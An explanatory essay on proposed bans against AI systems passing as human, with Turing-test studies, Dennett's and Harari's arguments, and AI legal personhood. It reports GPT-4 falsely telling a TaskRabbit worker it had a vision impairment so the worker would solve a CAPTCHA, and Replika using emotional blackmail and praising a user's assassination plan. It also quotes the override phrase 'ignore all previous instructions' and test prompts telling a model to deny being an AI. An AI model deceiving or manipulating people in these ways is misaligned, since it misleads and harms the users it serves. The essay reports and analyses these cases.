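# Banning AI systems from passing as human, and the problem of defining personhood

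## What it means for an AI system to pass as human

An AI system passes as human when someone dealing with it believes it is a human being, whether or not anyone intended this. A customer in a hurry may mistake a bank's website chatbot for an employee, even if the bank never meant to fool anyone. A fraudster may build a similar system specifically to make strangers on a dating site believe they are talking to a person. Since 2018, legislators in several places have tried to prevent such false beliefs or limit the harm they do.

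The issue drew wide public attention in May 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that made phone calls for its users. At the company's developer conference, the chief executive played a recording of Duplex calling a hair salon to book an appointment. The synthetic voice said "um" and "mm-hmm" as a person might, and the employee who answered gave no sign of knowing that the caller was a machine. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google said it was designing the feature with disclosure built in.

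Duplex handled only a few kinds of errands, such as booking a table or a haircut. By 2026, individuals could do something similar with general-purpose software. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) that people could set up to phone others while posing as a human. Marcus gives the example only one sentence and doesn't say how many such calls were made, so it is evidence that they are possible, but not that they are common. Marcus considered it reason enough to revive the philosopher Daniel Dennett's call to outlaw "counterfeit people".

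### How a machine comes to seem human

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing plausibly. People wrote most of that text, so the model can produce fluent sentences about hangovers, first love or a bad day at work. Developers then train it further on human judgements of its answers. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) say this later training removed many of the turns of phrase that used to give machine text away.

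Without further instruction, such a model usually writes as an assistant, often an openly artificial one. The operator, the business that offers the system to users, can change that with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's conversation begins and that the user does not normally see. Suppose a dental practice writes, "You are Jane, the receptionist. You are warm, a little brisk, and you keep your answers short." The model will then write in that character. If a patient asks whether Monday is busy, it may well reply that Mondays are always mad, even though nobody at the practice wrote that line and Jane has never experienced a Monday.

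A character like this, with a name, a manner and sometimes a profession, is a persona. Jane's prompt doesn't mention whether she is human, and the patient assumes that she is. An operator can also go further. The prompts that Gausen and colleagues used in their tests ranged from a plain "You are a helpful assistant", through one that gave the model a woman's name, to an order never to admit being an AI. Gausen and colleagues separate a system's role from its identity. Jane can truly be the practice's receptionist, in the sense that the software takes the bookings, but Jane is not a human being.

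Jane needs a voice to answer the phone. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* that many voice agents run separate programs in sequence. One turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes the reply, and a third program reads it aloud. The third program has little or no information about the conversation, so it may deliver an apology and a price in much the same tone. Newer "full-duplex" systems listen and speak at the same time, so their rhythm is closer to that of ordinary conversation.

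Memory adds to the effect. A language model by itself doesn't remember past conversations, but the software around it can store notes or old messages and give it the relevant ones when the same person returns. Jane can then greet a patient by asking about last month's wisdom tooth. The setting also matters. Someone who opens a chatbot's own website knows they are talking to an AI, but a patient who calls a dental practice expects a human receptionist, and a phone call has no screen to show a label.

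### How well people can still tell

The standard experiment goes back to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026, first circulated in 2025) ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human witness and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to pick the human. Longer messages from the AI systems took longer to arrive, as they would if a person were typing them.

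The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. One only told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The other also gave it the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The table shows how often the interrogator picked the machine as the human instead of the real person, which would happen in 50% of games by guessing.

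| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used its persona, interrogators chose it over an actual human nearly three times out of four, more often than if they had been guessing. This can happen because interrogators rely on their own ideas of how people and machines write, and a system can fit their idea of a person better than a given person does. Some participants even picked ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

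Most interrogators made small talk, which did not help them much, and questions about human experience were among the least useful. Interrogators who typed something bizarre or tried a known trick such as "ignore all previous instructions" were the most accurate. Longer games did not help interrogators. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 people and games fixed at 15 minutes, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

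The persona made a large difference, since without it GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a statement from the researchers' university, UC San Diego, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less good at working out what that would take. This may already be out of date. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 a description of their experiment, had it write its own role prompt, and added only a rule about the length of answers. They ran the test in Finnish and had predicted that Finns would catch the machine. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 could not decide. Judges went wrong most often when they relied on language, especially when they took slang as a sign of a human author. Thirty-six judges are too few to rule out a modest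 ability to tell human from machine, but the results show no sign of the advantage the researchers expected.

People in these experiments know that a machine is present and are looking for it. A patient who rings the dental practice has had no such warning, so the results may overstate how well people detect machines in daily life. Suspicion alone is not much help, however. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), a study of online discussion groups, reports that 61% of participants in groups with no AI believed that one had taken part, nearly the same share as in groups that did contain one. Knowing the other person may not help much either. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and let 20 friends and colleagues chat with the author and the imitation together. Thirteen picked the real author, which is indistinguishable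 from guessing in so small a sample.

AI systems pass as human less often in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues played short recorded dialogues to 397 people and asked whether the second speaker was human. Listeners said yes for 7% to 31% of the dialogues, depending on which of nine speech systems was used, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well enough, but listeners could recognise them by their mechanical rhythm, misplaced stress and lack of "um"s or audible breaths. In November 2026, Girard and colleagues compared six commercial speech systems, each with eight voices, with actors who had improvised as customer-service staff. The systems and actors spoke the same words and were heard over a simulated telephone line. Listeners picked the synthetic voice as the more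 human in 19% of trials. A separate group, asked which agent they would rather talk to, chose the synthetic voice in 36% of trials and liked the best system about as much as the actors, so a business can evidently satisfy customers with a voice that doesn't yet pass as human.

In short samples, copies of real voices can pass as human about as often as the real ones do. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners labelled cloned voices human 58% of the time and real ones 62%, a difference that could be chance. AI voices that weren't modelled on a particular person were labelled human 41% of the time, against 81% for the real voices they were compared with. However, each listener heard only single sentences read aloud, and the researchers had removed the breaths and hesitations from the human recordings, including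 some of the cues that Li and colleagues found missing from machines. Clones might be easier to detect in a conversation. AI agents can already fool some people on live video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people went on calls with an undisclosed AI agent. Some noticed within half a minute from the voice or the mouth, and others never noticed.

### Not knowing, losing sight, and knowing all along

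These experiments test whether people who don't know if they are dealing with a human or an AI can find out. The patient on the telephone is in that position. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, 62.6% of 503 British adults said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. The figure leaves out anyone who was fooled without ever becoming unsure. The obvious remedy for such people is to tell them at the start of the call that they are talking to an AI. This works only where the operator is willing to comply or afraid not to. A romance fraudster will not disclose the AI, so the remedy in that case has to be detection and punishment.

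Jane might instead be on a companion app, a product that offers a continuing personal relationship. A user could sign up in March knowing what Jane was and, after hundreds of evenings, lose sight of it by November. *RealityTest* treats this as a separate kind of case, in which awareness "may fade", but only 7 of its 356 collected reports concern companions or therapy. That is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the researchers chose part of their material for its subject and because people who have lost sight of something are badly placed to report it. A notice in March does nothing for this user in November. Reminders might help, and so might a truthful answer whenever the user asks. Gausen and colleagues favour the truthful answer because it leaves the fiction undisturbed for those who want it, but it requires the user to think of asking. When *RealityTest* gave people ambiguous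 scenarios and invited them to find out what they were dealing with, they asked directly in only 31% of their responses.

Other users never forget that Jane is software, but still apologise for missing an evening. Researchers have known of this response for decades. The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent language strengthens the effect, so knowing that one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) draws on older experiments in which people treated machines as social actors whenever the machines behaved a little like people.

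More disclosure cannot help someone who already knows they are talking to a machine. If there is a harm here, the remedy has to address the system's design or how the operator uses the person's attachment. Babel and colleagues cite recorded cases of Replika, a companion chatbot, using emotional blackmail to keep users talking. They propose a norm that human-like systems insist they are machines, but concede that a tutor or companion that keeps doing so may not work. There may also be no harm, and an adult who enjoys Jane's company knowing that Jane is a machine may need no remedy.

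When an AI system called Jane says "I missed you yesterday," the effect depends on what the user believes. If the user thinks Jane is a woman, the line is false evidence that she is human. If the user has half forgotten that Jane is an AI, the line helps them forget completely. If the user knows Jane is an AI, the line doesn't mislead them about what Jane is, though it may still mislead them about whether Jane felt anything.

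Legislators have four main instruments, which would affect Jane differently. A disclosure duty requires the operator to tell people that Jane is an AI system. An impersonation ban forbids Jane from claiming or implying that it is human, though people could dispute whether a first name or a remark about Mondays implies this. A feature ban prohibits human-like behaviour itself, such as expressing emotion or claiming friendship, so it would cover "I missed you yesterday" even if the user knows Jane is an AI system. A denial of legal personhood means that an AI system, unlike a company, cannot hold rights and duties of its own, and it would not change what Jane says.

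## The case for outlawing counterfeit people, and the objections

### From a red flag to a federal law

Three years before Google demonstrated Duplex, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015), in *Turing's Red Flag*, proposed a law to stop people mistaking machines for humans. The name honours Alan Turing and refers to a British act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh's law would require designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and each system would have to "identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". Walsh intended this as a summary of what the law should achieve and left the drafting to lawyers and engineers.

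Jane, the AI receptionist at the dental practice, breaks the second part by answering the phone without saying what it is. An announcement would fix that, but Jane might still break the first part if its voice and small talk led patients to think a woman had come on the line after a recorded message. Walsh compared the first part to a 2004 California law requiring toy guns displayed in public to be clear or brightly coloured so that police don't mistake them for real ones.

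Most of Walsh's examples had little to do with chatbots. Self-driving cars might carry special plates or a flashing magenta light so that other drivers could predict what they would do at a junction or in fog. Poker players would want to know if an opponent was a program. News text was a grey area, since few readers mind if software produces a table of share prices, but some might mind if it writes a match report. When Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, it replied, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status." Walsh accepted that this fooled hardly anyone, but he worried about the precedent, and about small children and people with dementia.

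The duty to identify oneself also covered dealings between machines, so a bot sent to buy a car would be told whether it was negotiating with a person. A bill introduced in the UK House of Commons in 2026 would create a similar duty by requiring bots to disclose their identity and purpose to websites, according to the law firm TLT (2026).

Walsh admitted the law would have drawbacks. Interactive fiction might be duller, and robots that care for the elderly might do the job better if they seemed human. The 1865 act had restricted cars more than safety required, partly to the benefit of the railways, and Parliament withdrew it after three decades. Walsh thought society might likewise repeal a Turing law once AI systems became normal. He answered the objection that the idea was premature by arguing that a new technology is most dangerous while people are still getting used to it.

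Later writers saw a more lasting danger. *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (Selinger and Pasquale, 2021) discusses the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's four "new laws of robotics", the second of which is that AI systems should not counterfeit humanity. In spring 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *The Economist* that the first regulation of AI should make it disclose that it is AI. *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history* (Bownds, 2023) reproduces the passage, in which Harari writes that if he cannot tell whether he is talking to a human, that is "the end of democracy".

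Dennett's essay appeared in *The Atlantic* a few weeks later, and the philosophy blog Daily Nous printed long extracts in *Dennett on AI*. Dennett called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw both making them and "passing along" ones that others had made, much as the law punishes both forgers and people who knowingly spend forged money.

Harari's version is narrower. Speaking at a United Nations summit in July 2023, he suggested 20 years in prison for people who fake humans and for platforms that fail to take effective measures against the fakes. But Mollman (2023) reports in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'* that he did not want to ban making such bots, only passing them off in public as real people. He would welcome an AI doctor as long as patients knew what it was. Harari kept to this position in *Why we should ban AI that pretends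 to be human* (2024).

Marcus's 2026 demand is in some ways the broadest. It would forbid anyone to present machine output as human, bar chatbots from using the first person, and prohibit deepfakes of living people without their express consent, with exceptions for obvious parody and similar cases. A reader of Marcus's post pointed out that this treats two separate problems as one. A fake video of a film star copies someone who can object to it or license it, whereas Jane copies nobody, so consent can't determine whether Jane is acceptable. The same reader asked whether a ban on invented people would extend to video games, or to films with digital extras in crowd scenes.

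### The ban on "I"

In *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns* (2023), the political scientist Kevin Munger had already proposed that language models should never call themselves "I", or use "we" for themselves and humans together. Munger argued that people who come to experience a chatbot as another person are "emotionally defrauded", because they overestimate how much human intention went into the text. Munger wanted chatbot output to look as plainly mechanical as a page of search results, if necessary through deliberately stilted grammar.

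In a *New York Times* report excerpted on FlowingData, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman shows what this might look like. He objects to ChatGPT's "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request" and suggests a sentence explaining that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. His version has the merit of naming the company responsible, but it is much longer, and the usual objection to the ban is convenience. When Cooperman (2026) raised the matter with ChatGPT in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, it replied that "I" was shorter and less awkward. Cooperman answered that a chatbot could often leave out the speaker and just write "Try another approach".

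Munger allowed that the rule against "I" might be hard to build into a model, although one commenter, Jacques Distler, called it trivial. A bigger problem is that the pronoun has little to do with whether people are deceived. Jane's remark that Mondays are always mad could easily convince a patient that Jane is human, though it contains no "I". A strict ban would also outlaw "I am an AI system", the most natural way of disclosing the truth. The rule makes more sense as a feature ban, meant to weaken attachment in users who already know they are talking to an AI. New York legislators considered a rule on first-person pronouns and dropped it.

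### Dennett's argument, step by step

Dennett's essay is short and moves quickly between money, trust, freedom and democracy. The philosopher John Danaher untangled it on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* Slightly rearranged, the steps are these:

1. People are inclined to trust anything that behaves like a human.
2. Once counterfeits are common, nobody can assume that a stranger is real, so trust declines.
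3. The powerful companies and governments that control the counterfeits can use people's misplaced trust to manipulate them.
4. Faced with all this, many people will stop paying attention and become passive.
5. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, so it cannot survive such manipulation and passivity.
6. Anything that puts democracy or freedom at such risk should be illegal, with severe punishment for those responsible.

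Dennett opens by comparing counterfeit people to counterfeit money, saying that societies have always treated counterfeiting as a grave crime because it undermines trust. Danaher leaves this comparison out of the steps of the argument. He considered making it the core but decided that this would not do Dennett justice, since Dennett soon turns from trust to freedom and then to civilisation as a whole.

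The history of counterfeiting is also less clear-cut than Dennett suggests. *Counterfeit digital persons*, by the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), doubts that false money did society much harm. He argues that it mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay salaries, and that in some periods it helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. Legislators abolished the death penalty for counterfeiting as power passed from monarchs to parliaments. In a comment on Schliesser's essay, Tim Worstall distinguished making coins from cheaper metal, which damaged confidence in money, from making them with the proper metal but bypassing the royal mint, which cost the king his fee.

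An AI system posing as a human resembles the cheap-metal coin, so the comparison supports part of Dennett's case. It fits less well once the fake is discovered. A shopkeeper who finds a forged note has lost the money, but a patient who learns that Jane is an AI still has an appointment on Monday. The comparison illustrates how fakes can harm people who never handle one, but the history of coinage can't establish whether AI systems do the same.

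Danaher also suspects that self-interest is part of the argument's appeal. Some early studies found that generative AI helped less skilled workers most, and highly educated people may dislike a technology that erodes their advantage. Danaher agrees that this guess about motives doesn't refute Dennett's fears about manipulation.

### How well the steps hold up

The first step has good support. Dennett claimed that even experts find the pull to see a person almost impossible to resist. In the first version of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen report that people who study language models or use chatbots every day were about as easy to fool as everyone else. Dennett may also have had a more personal reason for concern, because Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel had trained a chatbot on his writings. Experts on Dennett did better than chance at telling its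 answers from his, but they sometimes chose wrongly. Schliesser argues that the tendency to see a person is not automatic, since people have often treated animals, and other people, as mere things. The danger comes from companies that design their products to trigger it.

The study of online discussion groups offers some evidence for the second step too, since it found that people can suspect real people of being counterfeit even when no counterfeit is present. Schliesser thinks that societies can cope, because they have long fought identity thieves with passwords, passports and two-factor verification, and because marriages and politicians' votes still take place in person. But such checks have drawbacks. Mollman mentions Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which scans people's irises so that they can prove they are human. Schliesser worries most that fear of deception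 will lead governments to create a surveillance society.

Loss of trust is also hard for existing law to address. *Unsettled Law* (2024) raises the question of whether tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, should respond when society suffers slowly and no one can point to a concrete injury. If a thousand people become a little warier of strangers on the phone, none of them has much of a case, which is a reason to want a statute that a public authority can enforce.

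Critics have raised more objections to the fifth step. Schliesser argues that democracy has never depended on *informed* consent, which is probably unattainable in a large society where specialists hold most knowledge. Parties, newspapers, interest groups and civil servants make up for what individual voters don't know. Powerful people already controlled much of the public's attention a century ago. One of Schliesser's readers replied that voters don't have to be omniscient but do need some minimum of accurate information. That seems right, but Dennett still has to show that counterfeit people would push voters below that minimum. Danaher adds that AI systems can also tutor people and help them work, so Dennett has to assume that the harmful uses will outweigh the helpful ones.

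Harari describes a more specific way public debate might suffer. Someone who argues about abortion with a disguised bot will never persuade it, and everything they reveal helps it argue more effectively. This harm is plausible even if democracy as a whole is not at stake. The claim that democracy ends when people cannot tell humans from AI systems is much stronger. It is harder to defend because democracies still hold elections even though people often can't tell the difference in text.

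### Punishments and watermarks

Dennett wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the technical marks on AI output or passed along technology without them. He also proposed strict liability, under which a court could hold a company responsible without proof of negligence or bad intent. In December 2025 Tennessee State Senator Becky Massey introduced a bill that would have made it a Class A felony, the state's most serious class, to knowingly train an AI system to "simulate a human being", including in voice or mannerisms. The National Law Review objected that this would criminalise mainstream features of virtually every major chatbot. The bill that the governor signed in May 2026 only orders a state commission to study AI and report by the end of January 2027, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2026).

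One bill isn't enough evidence that harsh penalties are politically impossible, and the offence in Massey's bill was unusually broad. It covered chatbots that sounded human even if every user knew they were talking to a machine. A twenty-year prison sentence is easier to defend for someone who runs a romance fraud than for an engineer who gives a navigation app a pleasant voice, so a law with heavier penalties has to define the offence more precisely.

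Another reader of Marcus's post argued that fraudsters would ignore a ban, while honest businesses that make videos with AI avatars would have to stop. Fraud is already illegal, and this reader knew dozens of victims but had never heard of the authorities identifying the fraudster in any of their cases. Someone else replied that laws against fraud are still essential to controlling it. The objection is strong against relying on a ban to catch criminals, but weaker against rules for large companies and platforms, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose. Dennett and Harari mainly targeted these companies and platforms. Harari expected the threat of prison to quickly push technology companies to find ways to keep fake people off their platforms.

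Dennett modelled the marks on the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that copying machines can recognise. He proposed that computer scientists put a similar mark into AI output, and that phones, computers and televisions interrupt fake messages with a warning. Part of this is now law in California, where the AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The Act requires large AI providers to put hidden marks into the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer a free tool for detecting their own output. From 2027 big platforms may not knowingly remove such information, and from 2028 new cameras and phones must be able to mark genuine recordings.

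The penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each further day counting as another violation, is far from horrific. The requirement for hidden marks also leaves out text, where AI systems pass as human most easily. If Jane answers questions in a chat window on the practice's website, the messages don't need a mark.

### Whether Dennett could call them counterfeit

Some philosophers found it odd that Dennett made this argument. His best-known idea is the "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer, for example, does well to assume that it wants to win. Dennett also held that if the strategy works reliably and well enough for a system, then the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further hidden fact to discover. If usefulness is the test, it is hard to see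 what makes counterfeit people counterfeit. A commenter on Daily Nous imagined a reader of Dennett's books replying that it is *useful* to treat them as if they were real.

Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* argues that counterfeit people sound a lot like philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are exactly like conscious humans in every observable way but have no consciousness. Dennett spent years arguing against the idea of zombies. He thought that if nothing observable separates a zombie from a conscious human, then either both are conscious or neither is.

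One reply is that the intentional stance doesn't work very well for chatbots. In the 2023 discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher David Wallace noted that it works thoroughly for humans and hardly at all for thermostats, while for ChatGPT it helped a little but stopped working "pretty quickly". The reply becomes less convincing as the systems improve, and Danaher accepted that this might happen.

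Wallace's other reply, which doesn't depend on how good the systems are, is that Dennett wrote about counterfeit *people* and never held that everything with beliefs and desires is a person. Schliesser traces the distinction to a 1971 paper in which Dennett says that a person is an intentional system "whatever else a person might be". This leaves room for further requirements, and Dennett had his own list of them. A future Jane might therefore have beliefs about Monday's bookings and still not be a person.

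The point about zombies has a similar answer. A zombie matches a human in every observable respect, while Jane matches one only in a few minutes of telephone conversation about teeth. Dennett's view implies nothing about two things that seem alike in such a limited exchange. Similarly, a forged banknote can fool a shopkeeper but fail under an ultraviolet lamp.

Danaher adds that much of Dennett's worry would remain even if AI systems were persons in every important sense, because powerful people could still create huge numbers of them and direct them at everyone else. The objection also matters less for legislation than for philosophy. A patient who thinks Jane is a human being is mistaken, whichever theory of beliefs, consciousness or persons is right, and a law can address that mistake without using the word "counterfeit".

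### False belief, scale and manipulation

Dennett's argument combines several harms that call for different laws. One is that people falsely believe they are dealing with a human. Harari retells a test from before GPT-4's release in which the model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle designed to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it wasn't and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The truth might well have changed the worker's decision, so requiring AI systems to disclose what they are, or banning them from impersonating humans, would address the harm directly. Neither requires a ban on building systems that *could* pass as human, which is why Harari's narrower rule fits this harm better than Dennett's.

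Scale is a separate issue from deception, which long predates AI. A commenter on Munger's essay described poorly paid workers who already play invented characters on dating apps, sometimes keeping a customer interested for years. A law against AI impersonation wouldn't apply to them. AI lowers the cost, since an operator can run a million such characters without hiring anyone. TLT reports that bot traffic on the internet now exceeds human traffic, but that figure includes programs that only fetch web pages, so it is a poor measure of the number of fake people. If scale is the problem, the natural remedies are marks that software can detect and a duty on platforms to find and remove mass-produced accounts. Labels help only if platforms or readers use them to filter content.

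A chatbot can manipulate people who know it is a machine, as in two of Harari's own examples. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, risked and lost his job in 2022 because he believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and afraid of being switched off. He worked on LaMDA and knew it was software. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen, had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, a "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika, and Sarai had praised the plan. Replika's makers sell it openly as an AI companion, so Chail would probably have learned nothing new from a notice that Sarai was an AI. As Harari acknowledges, Chail apparently already had mental difficulties and thought of the assassination himself, so the case is poor evidence of how much a chatbot can do on its own.

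Harari's proposed ban would not have changed either man's situation. Harari has since put more weight on intimacy. He warned in August 2026 that AI companions will learn a user's "emotional buttons" through hours of daily conversation, according to *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Operators have a reason to let this happen. In *Robert* (Hindi, 2025), the researcher Lionel Robert calls users' dependence on chatbots "problematic" but "good for business". Experiments on how disclosure changes persuasion and attachment are relevant to how much of this harm would remain under the ban.

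One response is to ban human-like features, as Marcus's rule against the first person would. But Danaher doubts that the threat to freedom comes mainly from the person-like qualities of AI. A feed can steer people by choosing what they read, even if it has no name or voice and never uses "I". If Danaher is right, a ban on human-like behaviour would miss much of the manipulation and also prohibit a good deal of harmless charm. A better-aimed law would restrict what operators may do with a user's trust. It would cover, for example, having Jane plead with a lonely customer not to cancel a subscription, even if the customer never believed Jane was a woman.

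## Human being, person and legal person

An impersonation ban would stop Jane, the dental practice's AI receptionist, from claiming to be human. Some legislators also want to stop Jane from claiming to be alive or to have feelings, and others have introduced bills declaring that no AI system can be a person. These rules depend on different concepts, which are easy to confuse because most people are human beings, self-aware thinkers and holders of legal rights.

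A human being is a member of the human species. A moral person is a being with the capacities, such as self-awareness, that philosophers think give it special moral standing. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Most legal systems recognise two kinds, as Chesterman explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). Natural persons qualify simply by being human, while juridical persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them.

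| | Human being | Moral person | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| Company | No | No, on most views | Yes |
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | No | No | Yes |
| Imagined AI system with feelings | No | Only if it also has capacities such as reason and self-awareness | Only if the law makes it one |

An entity can have legal rights without being self-aware. A newborn, for example, can inherit a house before it can think of itself as the owner. A company can also own a house, and a few philosophers argue that companies are moral persons too. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has legal standing so that human guardians can protect it. Māori communities along the river regard it as an ancestor, but its standing in court doesn't depend on whether it has thoughts.

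The imagined AI system is harder to classify because a being can feel without being a person. A mouse can suffer, which is a good reason not to hurt it, but few philosophers would call it a person. An AI system that felt distress and nothing more would be in a similar position.

### What Locke and Dennett ask of a person

The English philosopher John Locke distinguished human beings from persons in 1694, in a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. A person, he wrote, is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can recognise itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. Being human meant having the right kind of living body. Locke retold a story about a parrot that gave sensible answers to a prince's questions. If the story were true, he argued, people would call the creature a very intelligent parrot, not a man. Similarly,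 Jane isn't human however well it talks, whether or not it thinks.

Locke also called "person" a forensic term, meaning that it concerns who deserves praise or punishment for past actions. For him, people are answerable for what they did because they are conscious of having done it. Jane knows about last month's wisdom tooth only from a stored note. People keep diaries too, but they usually remember something of what the diary describes.

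It is also unclear which entity would be the candidate for personhood, since the same model may be answering a thousand calls as Jane while it writes school essays elsewhere. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that this "swarm-like" character would count against personhood even if the systems were conscious, because a person has to be a single subject whose experience endures over time.

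Dennett gave a longer list in "Conditions of Personhood" (1976). He considered six conditions necessary for being a moral person: the being is rational, others can attribute mental states to it, they take a certain attitude towards it, it can return that attitude, it can communicate in language, and it is conscious of itself in a special way.

A current chatbot does well on rationality and mental states if the test is Dennett's intentional stance, because anyone who assumes that Jane knows the opening hours and wants to fill the gaps on Monday will predict most of Jane's replies.

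The condition about attitudes is stranger, because Dennett thought that treating something as a person is part of what makes it one, not just a response to finding out that it is one. Some users treat chatbots this way, and Parham (2026), in *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*, describes a small number who have exchanged vows with theirs. Most patients probably wouldn't treat Jane as a person once they knew what it was.

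A chatbot seems to return the attitude and to communicate, but it's hard to be sure that it does either. Under the theory of meaning Dennett took from the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker must intend the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do. Jane may write, "You sound nervous, so I've booked you a longer appointment," as a receptionist with such intentions would, but the sentence alone isn't enough to tell whether anything in the model amounts to an intention.

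Jane most clearly fails the condition of self-consciousness. Dennett meant by this the ability to judge one's own desires and try to change them, like a smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes. Some models can notice their own states to a degree, but Dennett's condition requires more than that. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) cites work in which models detected and reported changes in their own internal activity. If the practice rewrites the prompt on Tuesday to make Jane cold and evasive, Jane has no standards of its own by which to object, and nobody is left to answer for what it promised on Monday. The underlying model may have steadier tendencies, since developers train it to refuse some instructions, but whether it endorses them in Dennett's sense is an open question.

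Dennett didn't think that meeting all six conditions was enough to make a being a person, because he saw the person as an ideal that human beings only approximate. A newborn fails nearly all of the conditions, but hardly anyone concludes that newborns don't matter. Moral personhood therefore can't be a being's only claim to protection.

### A bundle of rights and duties

The law doesn't require a legal person to have any of these capacities. Legal personhood consists of powers, protections and duties, such as owning property, making contracts, going to court and paying damages, and few legal persons have all of them. For example, a newborn can inherit a house but can't sell it, and a company can sell a house but can't vote or marry. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, but that they don't have to and shouldn't for now.

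The main practical argument for making an AI system a legal person is that it may cause harm for which no human is clearly to blame. Suppose Jane tells a patient with a spreading infection that it can wait until Monday. The practice set the system up as instructed, the developer tested the model with reasonable care, and no human wrote the advice. The patient might lose a negligence claim against either the practice or the developer, because such a claim requires proof of carelessness. If Jane were a legal person with insurance or money of its own, the patient could sue Jane. In 2017 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused.

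Chesterman objects that if an AI system were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to collect from the system, and they would get nothing if it owned nothing. Owners would also have a reason to create AI persons to take the blame. Chesterman would rather impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security for potential harm, so that a human or a company remains responsible. Businesses don't need AI systems to be legal persons in order to trade through them, because American law already recognises contracts made through automated agents and treats the software as an extension of whoever uses it.

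Delaware may soon test how serious the danger is. Parham reports that the state's secretary of state wants to create companies that AI systems would run entirely. The companies could own assets and go to court, and each would have "a liability shield for its owner or parent company". Ordinary companies also have liability shields, but human directors run them and can answer for their decisions. Hoel and Aguirre see machine-run companies as a step on a slippery slope towards AI systems with enough rights to disempower humans. That is a prediction, and a legislature could stop granting rights before that point. But such companies would already give AI systems much of the bundle without anyone having decided that AI systems are persons.

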